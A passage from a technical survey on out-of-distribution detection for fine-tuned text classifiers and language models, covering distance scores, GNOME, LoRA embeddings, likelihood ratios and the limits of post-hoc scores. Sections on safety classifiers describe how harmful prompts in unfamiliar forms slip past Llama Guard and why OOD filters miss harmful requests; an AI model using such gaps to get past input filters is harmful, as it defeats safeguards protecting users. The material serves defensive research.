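| | 1 | 93.8 | 25.4 | 86.8 |
| | 10 | 93.9 | 61.8 | 81.3 |
| News, unseen topics | 0 | 5.0 | 93.9 | – |
| | 1 | 74.5 | 62.6 | 79.4 |
| | 10 | 89.0 | 47.9 | 67.6 |

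Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, and the IMDB results support this most strongly. The classifier was as accurate after one epoch as after ten, but the nine extra epochs added 36 points to the Mahalanobis error. Early stopping is a poor tradeoff on 20 Newsgroups, because most of the increase in error came in the first epoch. Stopping there reduces error by 6 points but accuracy by almost 7. On the news topics, stopping after one epoch gives both lower accuracy and higher error.

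For distance scores, a sensible rule is therefore to stop fine-tuning when accuracy on held-out ID texts levels off, which a developer can see without any OOD data. MSP improved with more epochs on two of the three pairs and did not get worse on the third. For large language models, *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that the conflict between accuracy and detection eases when the model learns to generate the label as text.

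Training only the classification head leaves the pre-trained embeddings unchanged, but the resulting classifier is not accurate enough. On 20 Newsgroups, the best head-only classifier of Uppaal and colleagues was 61 percent accurate after 100 epochs, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 86 percent in ten. A frozen network also remains weak on unseen classes.

### Keeping a copy of the pre-trained model

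A developer can instead fine-tune as usual and keep the original model for detection. GNOME, the combined score of Chen and colleagues, computes the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance in both networks, $d_{\text{pre}}$ and $d_{\text{ft}}$. It standardises each with the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of that distance on held-out ID texts, and averages the two:

$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

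Suppose the news classifier's ID headlines have an average distance of 770 in both networks, with a standard deviation of 40 in the pre-trained network and 60 in the fine-tuned one. A film review with distances of 1,170 in the pre-trained network and 800 in the fine-tuned one is 10 and 0.5 standard deviations above average. Its GNOME score is the negative mean of these two numbers, −5.25. A headline about a volcano with distances of 790 and 1,010 is 0.5 and 4 standard deviations above average, so its score is −2.25. If the two standardised distances of ID headlines were independent and normally distributed, the threshold for 95 percent recall would be −1.16, and GNOME would reject both texts. The pre-trained network alone would accept the volcano headline, and the fine-tuned network alone would accept the film review.

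Averaging can mask an unusually low score from one network. A text that lies 2 standard deviations out in one network and exactly at the average in the other gets a score of −1.0, which passes. The first network alone would have rejected it, because the threshold for a single normally distributed distance is 1.64 standard deviations.

GNOME had an FPR95 of 36.9 percent on background shift, compared with 29.9 percent for the pre-trained distance, and 36.1 percent on semantic shift, compared with 33.9 percent for the fine-tuned distance. Its average over all eight pairs was 36.5 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the best existing method, fine-tuning with the margin loss. GNOME also fails where both distances fail, as with Wikipedia comments and tweets.

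Two further tests by Chen and colleagues help explain the gain. An ensemble of fine-tuned classifiers that differed only in the random seed averaged 56.1 percent with two members and 55.4 with five, so adding networks is not enough unless they contain different information. The two distances also have to be computed separately and combined at the end, because merging the embeddings into one vector first raised the error on semantic shift by about 20 points.

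This gain requires a second pass through a network for every text, a second set of class means and a second covariance matrix. RoBERTa-base has roughly 125 million parameters, which take up about half a gigabyte in the usual 32-bit format. The second pass doubles the computation, but the two passes can run in parallel, and the delay is small anyway for a model that takes tens of milliseconds per text. Training and labels do not change. Several classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model can share one pre-trained copy, though each needs its own means and covariance.

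The two networks can also work in sequence. Yang, Kar and colleagues first used KNN distance in a pre-trained network to reject images from other domains, with a threshold that kept 99 percent of the training images, and then scored the rest with the fine-tuned network. The table shows average FPR95 in percent over ten datasets, each from a single domain such as satellite pictures or tissue samples. The fine-tuned network is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

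| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| KNN, pre-trained | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| KNN, fine-tuned | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Pre-trained filter, then fine-tuned KNN | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The filter removed most of the errors on other domains and didn't change the detection of unseen classes. But it depends on clean training data. On an eleventh dataset, photographs of rocks, outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop pushed the filter's threshold so high that 52.5 percent of images from other domains passed. Setting the threshold to keep 98 percent of the training images instead of 99 lowered this to 27.9 percent. A filter on text would save some computation compared with GNOME, because the classifier wouldn't have to process the texts it rejects. But the filter also rejects about 1 percent of ID texts, so the operator has to set the second threshold a little lower to keep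 total recall at 95 percent.

Developers who keep a copy of a large language model from before fine-tuning can also use it to detect out-of-distribution text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares the probability that the base model gives a text with the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and newer encoders

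Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) could make the second copy almost free to store. It freezes the pre-trained weights and trains two thin matrices for a layer, whose product is added to the layer's weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $W$ has 589,824 entries. If $B$ and $A$ have rank 8, they have 12,288 entries together, about 2 percent as many. Developers usually merge the product $BA$ into $W$ before deployment to speed up the model. If they keep it separate, they can get both the classifier's embedding and the pre-trained one by running the same network twice, once with $BA$ and once without it.

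*Beyond Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 workshop paper, takes embeddings directly from the unmerged LoRA modules and reports better OOD detection, especially for near-OOD inputs. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) also uses the LoRA layers to build a monitor that filters the inputs of fine-tuned language models.

The adapted embedding can lose its background features even when the original weights are frozen, because a low-rank change can still alter the output a great deal. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on intent data, using GPT-style models and the energy score. With GPT-J, the largest of them, the AUROC on CLINC150 was 98.4 percent for full fine-tuning and between 97.8 and 98.5 for LoRA, depending on the number of trained parameters. On banking requests with unseen intents,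 it was 93.7 percent for full fine-tuning and between 94.7 and 95.8 for LoRA. Training only the head gave 91.9 percent on CLINC150 and 89.1 percent on the banking requests. LoRA therefore seems at least as good as full fine-tuning for semantic shift in a model of that size. The tests did not include background shift, the kind for which ordinary fine-tuning harms detection.

Recent work with newer encoders mostly leaves them frozen. *Trust The Typical*, which calls the trade-off the "fine-tuning paradox", uses embeddings from three of them, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. Its detector summarises how a new text's neighbours relate to those of about 40,000 safe prompts, and fits a density to these summaries. At a threshold that catches 95 percent of the offensive texts in the OffensEval benchmark, it wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of safe prompts, against 75.2 percent for the best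 competing method. The safe prompts came from collections of chatbot instructions and the offensive texts from a different dataset, so the two differ in source as well as in harmfulness, and frozen embeddings are best at detecting differences in source. There is no comparison with fine-tuned versions of the same encoders, so it is unclear how much of this ability fine-tuning would remove.

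## Fine-tuned large language models and safety classifiers

Developers also fine-tune large language models as classifiers, for example to decide whether a chatbot should answer a request. A large language model generates each token by computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Meta's Llama 2, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. To get a class label, developers either add a classification head or read the probabilities of the label words.

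### A new head or the label words

When a large language model is fine-tuned as a classifier, a new head replaces the layer that predicts the next token. The head usually takes the last token's vector as input. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one reflects the whole text. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) puts such a head on GPT-2, a small generative model, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The head produces one logit per class, so the formulas for MSP and energy stay the same. With two classes and ordinary fine-tuning, the two scores should again rank texts almost identically.

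The alternative keeps the original output layer. Developers put the text into a prompt that asks for a label, and compare the probabilities of the possible answers. *Trust The Typical* does this with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which answers "safe" or "unsafe". With $\ell$ for the log-probabilities of the two words,

$$p(\text{safe}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{safe}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{safe}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

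$p(\text{safe})$ is the probability of one particular class, while MSP is the probability of whichever class is most likely. If Llama Guard is 99 percent sure that a request is unsafe, $p(\text{safe})$ is 1 percent and MSP is 99 percent. An OOD detector that uses MSP would accept the request as familiar, which is correct because Llama Guard's training data included unsafe requests.

Energy needs more care, because developers can sum over the label words only or over the whole vocabulary. Let $u_w$ be the logit of token $w$, $C$ the set of label words and $V$ the vocabulary:

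$$S_C = \log \sum_{w \in C} e^{u_w}, \qquad S_V = \log \sum_{w \in V} e^{u_w}$$

The difference $S_C - S_V$ is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the label words. Suppose a model must classify two texts as "politics", "sport" or "business". The logits are invented, and the third column gives the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all other tokens' logits.

| Text | Logits of the label words | Other tokens | MSP over the labels | $S_C$ | $S_V$ | Probability of any label word |
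|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline about a cabinet reshuffle | 18, 11, 10 | 9 | 0.9988 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 99.99% |
| Review of a novel about a prime minister | 14, 7, 6 | 13 | 0.9988 | 14.00 | 14.31 | 73% |

MSP cannot separate these texts, but both energies and the total probability of the label words can. The total probability measures how likely the model is to answer with a label at all. It may stop being useful after longer fine-tuning, because a model that has learned to answer every prompt with a label word gives those words nearly all the probability, even when the input is a shopping list.

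Many commercial providers return log-probabilities rather than logits. A developer who puts log-probabilities into the energy formula gets $S_C - S_V$ instead of the energy. MSP over the labels is unaffected because every log-probability differs from its logit by the same constant, which cancels.

### Distances in larger models

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, an early study from 2023, tested Meta's LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, models of every size separated far-OOD texts almost perfectly, but only the largest did satisfactorily on near-OOD texts. Fine-tuning improved near-OOD detection significantly. RoBERTa's embeddings follow a similar pattern.

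Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings, did exceptionally well. The proposed explanation is that LLaMA's embeddings are isotropic, meaning spread about evenly in all directions, while those of BERT-type models lie in a narrow cone, where all angles are small. In pre-trained RoBERTa, the average angle between a newsgroup post and its class mean has a cosine of 0.997, so cosine distance has little room to tell texts apart. In an isotropic space with 4,096 dimensions, the embedding size of Llama 2 7B, the cosine between two unrelated vectors is near zero with a standard deviation of 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 would already indicate that two texts are related.

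Isotropy would also make the covariance matrix unnecessary. If the variance is the same in every direction, Mahalanobis distance is rescaled Euclidean distance, and for embeddings and class means of length one it ranks texts as cosine distance does. Estimating the matrix's 8.4 million distinct entries could then only add noise. Real embeddings are not always isotropic. In one experiment in *Trust The Typical*, with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.4 percent and Euclidean distance 73.3 percent.

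*Beyond Fine-Tuning* tested distances on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned with LoRA to answer medical multiple-choice questions with a single-token label. It averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of using only the last token's vector. It compared the last layer's vectors with the short vectors that LoRA's first matrix produces in every layer, concatenated into one. The OOD texts were exam questions from another collection. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

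| OOD questions | Last layer, Mahalanobis | Last layer, relative Mahalanobis | LoRA vectors, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 42.8 | 68.8 | 81.4 |
| Anatomy | 31.2 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| College biology | 77.4 | 99.8 | 89.0 |
| Computer science | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Professional law | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

The plain distance on the last layer was worse than chance for the two medical subjects, so it usually placed anatomy questions closer to the training data than it placed held-out questions from the training collection. The LoRA vectors fixed this without the extra background dataset that the relative distance used here. These results do not establish whether a medical model should reject anatomy questions. Mahalanobis distance on either embedding was barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers, with AUROCs between 51 and 53 percent. Adding the entropy of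 the answer token raised the AUROC to 59 percent at best.

### What averaging over tokens hides

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide what makes it unusual, as *AP-OOD* shows with a small example. Suppose every in-distribution text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every out-of-distribution text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

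The proposed remedy starts from the fact that a squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions $w_j$, each of which compares the text's average vector with the mean of the training data. AP-OOD gives every direction its own weighted average of the token vectors $z_t$:

$$\bar z_j = \sum_t a_{jt}\, z_t, \qquad a_{jt} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_s}}$$

With $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally, and the method then reduces to Mahalanobis distance if there are as many directions as dimensions. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to tokens that point along $w_j$. In the example, the direction (1, 1) gives most of the weight to the familiar text's first token, so the projection of the weighted average is near 2. The projection is 0 for the foreign text. The detector learns its directions from ID texts while the language model stays frozen.

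The text experiments in *AP-OOD* cover summarisation and translation, which have no classes, so MSP and energy don't apply. With a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7 percent over four OOD sets, compared with 39.7 percent for Mahalanobis distance and 60.6 percent for KNN distance on averaged vectors. The gain was largest on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where FPR95 was 12.9 percent, down from 92.2 percent with Mahalanobis distance. The gain was small for translation, where every method's average FPR95 was at least 70 percent. The only classifier in the paper's experiments labels recordings of machines, and on that task AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 22.4 percent and MSP had 36.4 percent.

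### The fine-tuned model against its base model

A generative model assigns a probability to the text itself, which provides another out-of-distribution score. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* compares this probability before and after fine-tuning.

The argument starts with a result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability of a text under the ID distribution and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ its probability under the OOD distribution. Among all detectors that accept 95 percent of ID texts, the one that thresholds the ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ accepts the fewest OOD texts, so no score can have a lower FPR95. Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, so the method needs a stand-in. It assumes that OOD texts are ordinary human language, which the base model has learned from its huge training corpus,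 and it uses the fine-tuned model as the estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$. In the orientation used here, the score is

$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{ft}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} = \sum_t \Big[\log p_{\text{ft}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. Using $p_{\text{ft}}$ alone amounts to assuming that OOD texts are random strings, and it has a bias towards short texts. Suppose a long newsgroup post has a log-probability of −750 under the fine-tuned model and −900 under the base model, while a short film sentence has −50 and −45. The fine-tuned model alone ranks the film sentence as far more familiar. The ratio gives 150 for the post and −5 for the sentence.

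The table gives FPR95 in percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column comes from pre-trained RoBERTa for the newsgroups and from a fine-tuned intent classifier for the other three sets.

| ID texts | OOD texts | Fine-tuned probability alone | Likelihood ratio | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
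| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 93.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| ROSTD | Its OOD requests | 16.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 2 other intents | 39.1 | 2.9 | 12.0 |
| CLINC150 | Its OOD requests | 53.8 | 38.4 | 9.2 |

The ratio clearly beats Mahalanobis distance only on SNIPS. It does much worse on CLINC150, probably because it doesn't use the intent labels, and 150 intents provide a lot of information about which inputs are in-distribution. It also needs a pass through each of two models with billions of parameters, while the distance needs one pass through a much smaller model.

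The comparison includes neither the energy score nor MSP. The newsgroup results include a baseline credited to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed MSP, but its result on RTE is the one that Uppaal and colleagues obtained with Mahalanobis distance after ordinary fine-tuning. MSP did far worse in the same experiment.

The ratio works if fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the ID texts, as it did in these experiments. Training a classifier only on the label, through a new head or a label word, does not directly teach the model to assign the input text a higher probability. The ratio could then detect OOD texts little better than chance.

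In tests on question answering, the ratio's performance depended heavily on which text it covered. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had AUROCs of 21 and 13 percent on two sets of general questions, far below chance, while the ratio for the model's answer given the question reached 74 and 75 percent. For a model fine-tuned on legal text, the ratio for the answer given the question had AUROCs of 39 and 13 percent, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 91 and 89 percent. A developer would need OOD examples to know which version to use.

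Spam filtering tests the assumption that out-of-distribution text is ordinary language. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages only and compared its probabilities with those of the base model. FPR95 was 4.3 percent on the Enron emails, 48.7 percent on text messages and 29.6 percent on the SpamAssassin collection. The fine-tuned model's probability alone reduced the last two figures to 8.8 and 9.6 percent. The researchers attribute this to misspelled words in the spam texts and technical headers in the SpamAssassin emails, which the base model does not represent well. Replacing the base model with one fine-tuned on spam cut FPR95 to at most 0.5 percent on all three datasets, but this requires examples of spam.

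### Harmful requests as out-of-distribution text

Safety classifiers usually learn from examples of both safe and harmful requests, so familiar kinds of harmful request are ID. They are weaker on harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. In *AdaptiveGuard*, a version of Llama Guard with eight billion parameters caught 72 percent of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but between 12 and 50 percent of the same prompts when they were put into three other forms. The GPT-2 classifier used Mahalanobis distance to flag prompts in unseen forms, with a recall of 95.5 percent and a precision of 96.8 percent. Its training included other prompts of this kind and pushed their energies away from those of ID prompts, so the result is not purely post-hoc. The changes of form resemble a background shift, which distance scores can detect well.

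*Trust The Typical* treats every harmful text as OOD and uses only safe prompts as reference data. It applies energy, KNN distance and Mahalanobis distance to text embeddings and tests them on twelve benchmarks, six with toxic comments and six with harmful requests. Harmful text is the positive class, so the error is the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95 percent of the harmful texts. A random score would have an error of 95 percent. The table shows AUROC and this error, both in percent, for five of the benchmarks.

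| Harmful texts | Energy: AUROC | Error | KNN: AUROC | Error | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 56.8 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 87.9 | 62.3 | 97.7 |
| HatEval, hateful tweets | 55.9 | 93.4 | 83.7 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 97.0 |
| BeaverTails, harmful requests | 51.7 | 96.3 | 22.1 | 99.7 | 25.2 | 99.7 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 58.1 | 96.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 | 41.5 | 99.0 |
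| MaliciousInstruct, harmful requests | 53.1 | 100 | 37.9 | 100 | 22.4 | 100 |

Over all twelve benchmarks, the error was above 80 percent for every score and above 92 percent for energy. The energy result is weak evidence about fine-tuned classifiers. *Trust The Typical* attributes the energy scores to "classifier logits", and the only such classifier it describes is a logistic regression on frozen embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. That regression learned to separate the safe texts from synthetic background data, so its logits reflect how much an input resembles real text. Harmful requests are also real text, so nothing in this training gives them lower scores.

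Mahalanobis distance fails for a different reason. A harmful request can be a short, grammatical instruction like a safe one, and may differ only in the writer's intent. Suppose this difference shifts the embedding by five standard deviations along one of 1,024 directions. That adds 25 on average to the squared distance. If the embeddings of safe texts are Gaussian, their squared distances average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so the shift is small compared with the ordinary variation. A threshold that keeps 95 percent of safe texts would catch only about 14 percent of the harmful ones. A classifier trained on harmful examples can learn to use that one direction and would then catch nearly all of them.

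This explains AUROCs near 50 percent, but Mahalanobis distance mostly has AUROCs far below that on harmful requests. When a safe prompt was paired with a harmful one from MaliciousInstruct, the safe prompt lay farther from the reference data in 78 percent of pairs. One likely cause is that the safe prompts are a mixed collection that includes unusual instructions and long passages, while a benchmark of harmful requests contains many similar short instructions that land near the middle of that collection.

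The choice of safe texts can make the task impossible or easy. In *Trust The Typical*, no method did much better than chance when preferred chatbot responses were the safe set and rejected responses to the same prompts were the harmful set. The preferred responses themselves contained profanity, and the cosine similarity between paired responses was above 0.95. Nearly all the methods did extremely well when the reference texts were mathematics problems and the OOD texts were about cooking or philosophy.

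The detector that *Trust The Typical* proposes, which did very well on OffensEval, also does worse on requests than on toxic comments. One version flagged between 16 and 81 percent of safe prompts on the six sets of harmful requests. Its low errors also depend on the test setup, because two of the four measures it computes for a new text use that text's nearest neighbours among the other test texts. Without these two, the error on four benchmarks was 21 to 35 percent, compared with less than 2 percent with all four measures. The detector may therefore do worse as a live filter that receives mostly safe requests, with few similar harmful ones to compare.

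Llama Guard's errors in the same tests need similar caution. When its written verdict is the score, its error is 100 percent on all twelve benchmarks, but this is largely an artefact of the verdict having few possible values. If the classifier misses more than 5 percent of the harmful texts, the only threshold that catches 95 percent of them flags every text. With $p(\text{safe})$ as the score, the error on the toxic comments was between 49 and 83 percent.

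OR-Bench comes closer to the problem a safety filter faces, because its safe prompts look most like harmful ones and often make chatbots refuse. Its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, so a detector can rely less on differences in source. The verdict from Llama Guard, which was trained on harmful examples, wrongly flagged 14.8 percent of the safe prompts, compared with 22.2 percent for the better version of the proposed detector and at least 68 percent for the older OOD scores.

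## Why a classifier's scores can miss unfamiliar text

With the same classifier and the same score, FPR95 can be near zero on one set of OOD texts and near 95 percent on another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no better score will fix this, because training on ID data alone does not teach a classifier what separates those data from other data. In one of their examples, a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane shares a feature that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, the classifier labels it with confidence, even though it looks like neither animal.

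By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector ranks inputs by the ratio of their probability under the OOD distribution to their probability under the ID distribution. Logit scores such as MSP measure how uncertain the label is, and distance scores measure how unusual the embedding is. Either may rise and fall with the ratio, but training does not ensure it, and neither score is designed using any information about the OOD inputs.

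### Doubtful labels and confident mistakes

ID inputs that fit two classes, such as the headline about the football stadium, get a low MSP and so pull the threshold down. Li and colleagues tested logit scores on such inputs in ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from several classes. They used human annotations to find the pictures that deserve more than one label, and took their OOD pictures from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024), which covers classes outside ImageNet's thousand. The logit scores separated the multi-label pictures from the OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. Energy could in principle avoid the problem, since two large logits raise it, but a network may not give ambiguous inputs two large logits.

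The opposite failure is an OOD input with a confident label, such as the film review that the news classifier files under sport. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger networks made similar mistakes. Logit scores for photographs of striped textures were almost indistinguishable from those for ImageNet pictures. MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5 percent across 14 image networks and three OOD sets.

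### Overlapping embeddings

Distance scores fail when the network gives in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs the same embeddings. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95 percent accuracy. This task doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. The embeddings of dogs fell almost entirely among those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7 percent.

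To measure the overlap in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the embeddings of labelled ID and OOD inputs, then tested it on new examples. No post-hoc score has labelled examples of both groups to learn from. If even the oracle confuses the two groups, they reason, no distance can separate them, so they call one minus its AUROC the irreducible error. The oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because Mahalanobis and KNN distance can draw curved boundaries that a linear classifier cannot.

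ImageNet may be a mild case of the loss of source information, because its classes span many visual domains. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that the loss is most severe when all the training classes share one source or style. A classifier trained only on one newspaper's headlines resembles the severe case, and fine-tuned text classifiers lose features that mark the source.

### Useful directions among irrelevant ones

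Mahalanobis distance can miss unfamiliar text even when the embedding contains the feature that distinguishes it. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) proves that when OOD embeddings are shifted copies of Gaussian ID embeddings, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends only on the length of the shift, measured in standard deviations, and not on its direction.

Suppose OOD texts lie three standard deviations from the ID mean along one direction and are distributed like ID texts in all the others. A detector that scores texts by their position along that direction has an AUROC of 98 percent. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 76 percent over 32 directions that include the right one, about 56 percent over all 768 directions, and 50 percent over 32 directions that exclude it.

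Li and colleagues ran a second oracle experiment to measure this loss. They computed the principal directions of the combined ID and OOD embeddings, and kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four ImageNet networks, and closed nearly all of the gap to the linear oracle for the two vision transformers. However, the best directions did not transfer to other OOD data. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for new ImageNet classes worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's nature photographs.

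Balachandran compared distances with a supervised reader on text, using fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers. The table shows the average AUROC over five runs, in percent.

| ID texts | OOD texts | Mahalanobis | KNN | Supervised reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Newsgroup posts | 92.7 | 92.4 | 99.4 |
| SST-2 | AG News | 94.0 | 92.8 | 97.2 |
| SST-2 | Multi-NLI sentence pairs | 89.8 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
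| 20 Newsgroups without one group | The missing group, on Mac hardware | 51.4 | 57.1 | 88.2 |

The comparison is loose because the reader used 77 numbers that mostly describe how the embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off. A reader given the embedding itself still reached 91 percent for the Mac newsgroup. The classifier had therefore kept much of what distinguishes those posts, but distances computed from ID data barely captured it. For texts from another task, the distances came within 7 points of the reader.

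ID data alone cannot show which embedding directions are best for detecting OOD inputs. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which turns it into Euclidean distance, detection of new ImageNet classes steadily improved. Podolskiy and colleagues found the opposite on CLINC150, where every variant of Mahalanobis distance did much better than Euclidean distance. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier improved several image detectors by keeping only the directions in which ID embeddings vary most. On CLINC150, the same step might remove the directions that distinguish OOD requests from ID ones.

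### A test on sentence pairs

For text, Li and colleagues tested BART, a pre-trained language model, fine-tuned on Multi-NLI. Each example is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier was 96.3 percent accurate on ID data. The OOD sets were SNLI, which has the same task but takes its sentences from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

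| OOD set | MSP | Largest logit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| QNLI | 82.6 | 88.4 | 82.7 | 88.3 |

All four scores did no better than chance on SNLI and only a little better than chance on QNLI. The experiment included no distance scores, so it supports only the part of the argument about logits. Distances in a pre-trained network often detect a change of source that a fine-tuned classifier's logits miss.

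It is doubtful whether a detector should reject SNLI at all. SNLI uses the same three labels that BART learned, and a classifier that has learned the task well should treat a caption much like any other sentence. Li and colleagues themselves argue that developers must choose between handling a mild shift and detecting it, and that outputs designed to stay the same under such a shift are a poor way to detect it. The SNLI result may therefore mean that the classifier handles the shift well.

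Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky distinguish between detecting new classes and detecting failures. A new-class detector should accept SNLI, while a failure detector should reject only the pairs that BART mislabels. Judging the result therefore requires knowing BART's accuracy on SNLI, which the experiment did not measure. That accuracy could be much lower than 96 percent, since the sentence-pair classifier that Arora and colleagues tested lost 22.6 points when the dataset changed. The QNLI result is stronger evidence of a problem, because deciding whether a sentence answers a question is a different task.

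### How far the argument goes

No fixed score can be best for every shift, as a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues illustrates. ID inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs have mean 2. The best score for this shift ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and has an AUROC of 92 percent. If the OOD inputs had mean −2 instead, the same score would have an AUROC of 8 percent. Scoring inputs by their distance from 0 gives 86 percent in both cases.

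A distance score therefore gives up some accuracy on any one shift to avoid very poor accuracy on others, and it works when the shift is large compared with the irrelevant variation. This fits the results on text, where KNN distance caught nearly all film reviews but missed most headlines on new topics. The argument rules out a guarantee for unknown inputs, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how often the failures will occur.

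Benchmarks can also make a score look worse than it is. Balachandran traced one AUROC far below chance to an OOD set of scanned memos, a class the classifier had been trained on. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.5 percent on the memos, which rose to 93.7 percent after Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the classifier.

### Larger models and combined scores

Out-of-distribution detection improves slowly as networks get larger and are pre-trained on more data. On the new ImageNet classes, the false positive rate of maximum softmax probability at 95 percent recall fell from 83.2 percent for ResNet-18, the smallest network, to 56.2 percent for a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. The linear oracle still had an error above 5 percent for that transformer, and the best of six post-hoc scores did much worse than the oracle.

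Pre-training may improve OOD detection partly because the pre-training data includes some of the OOD data. Detection improved sharply for networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection from which the OOD pictures came. This overlap may also affect results for language models, because their pre-training text may include the Wikipedia articles or reviews later used as OOD sets. Even an accurate classifier needs a separate test of OOD detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models under 21 post-hoc scores and found that higher ID accuracy did not generally bring better OOD detection.

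Combining scores helped only in some cases. Li and colleagues added normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores together, which improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on new ImageNet classes or on iNaturalist. ViM was also inconsistent. The scores in these combinations come from the same embedding, so none can supply a feature that the network has lost. GNOME does not have this limitation because it adds a distance from the pre-trained network.

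Ensembles and Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible sets of weights, have a different weakness. The models disagree less as the ID training data grow, because more data narrow the range of plausible weights. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian classification layer on pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and its OOD detection got worse with more training data. Similarly, a million extra headlines would reduce uncertainty about a news classifier's weights, but film reviews would be just as different from its training data.

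### An added class and training with outliers

A developer can instead train the classifier on examples of unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues call an extra class for "anything else" the most natural fix, since the classifier then learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, as the detector must. Outlier exposure keeps the original $K$ classes and trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly across them for each outlier.

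*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives what each method learns with unlimited data. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that an input is ID rather than one of the training outliers, and $p_k(x)$ the probability of class $k$ if it is ID. The probability of the extra class becomes $1-q(x)$, so the detector can use $q(x)$ directly. Outlier exposure gives

$$p_k^{\text{OE}}(x) = q(x)\,p_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

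and its MSP still depends on how doubtful the label is. Two invented inputs to the three-topic classifier show the difference.

| Text | $q(x)$, the added-class score | Largest $p_k(x)$ | MSP after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
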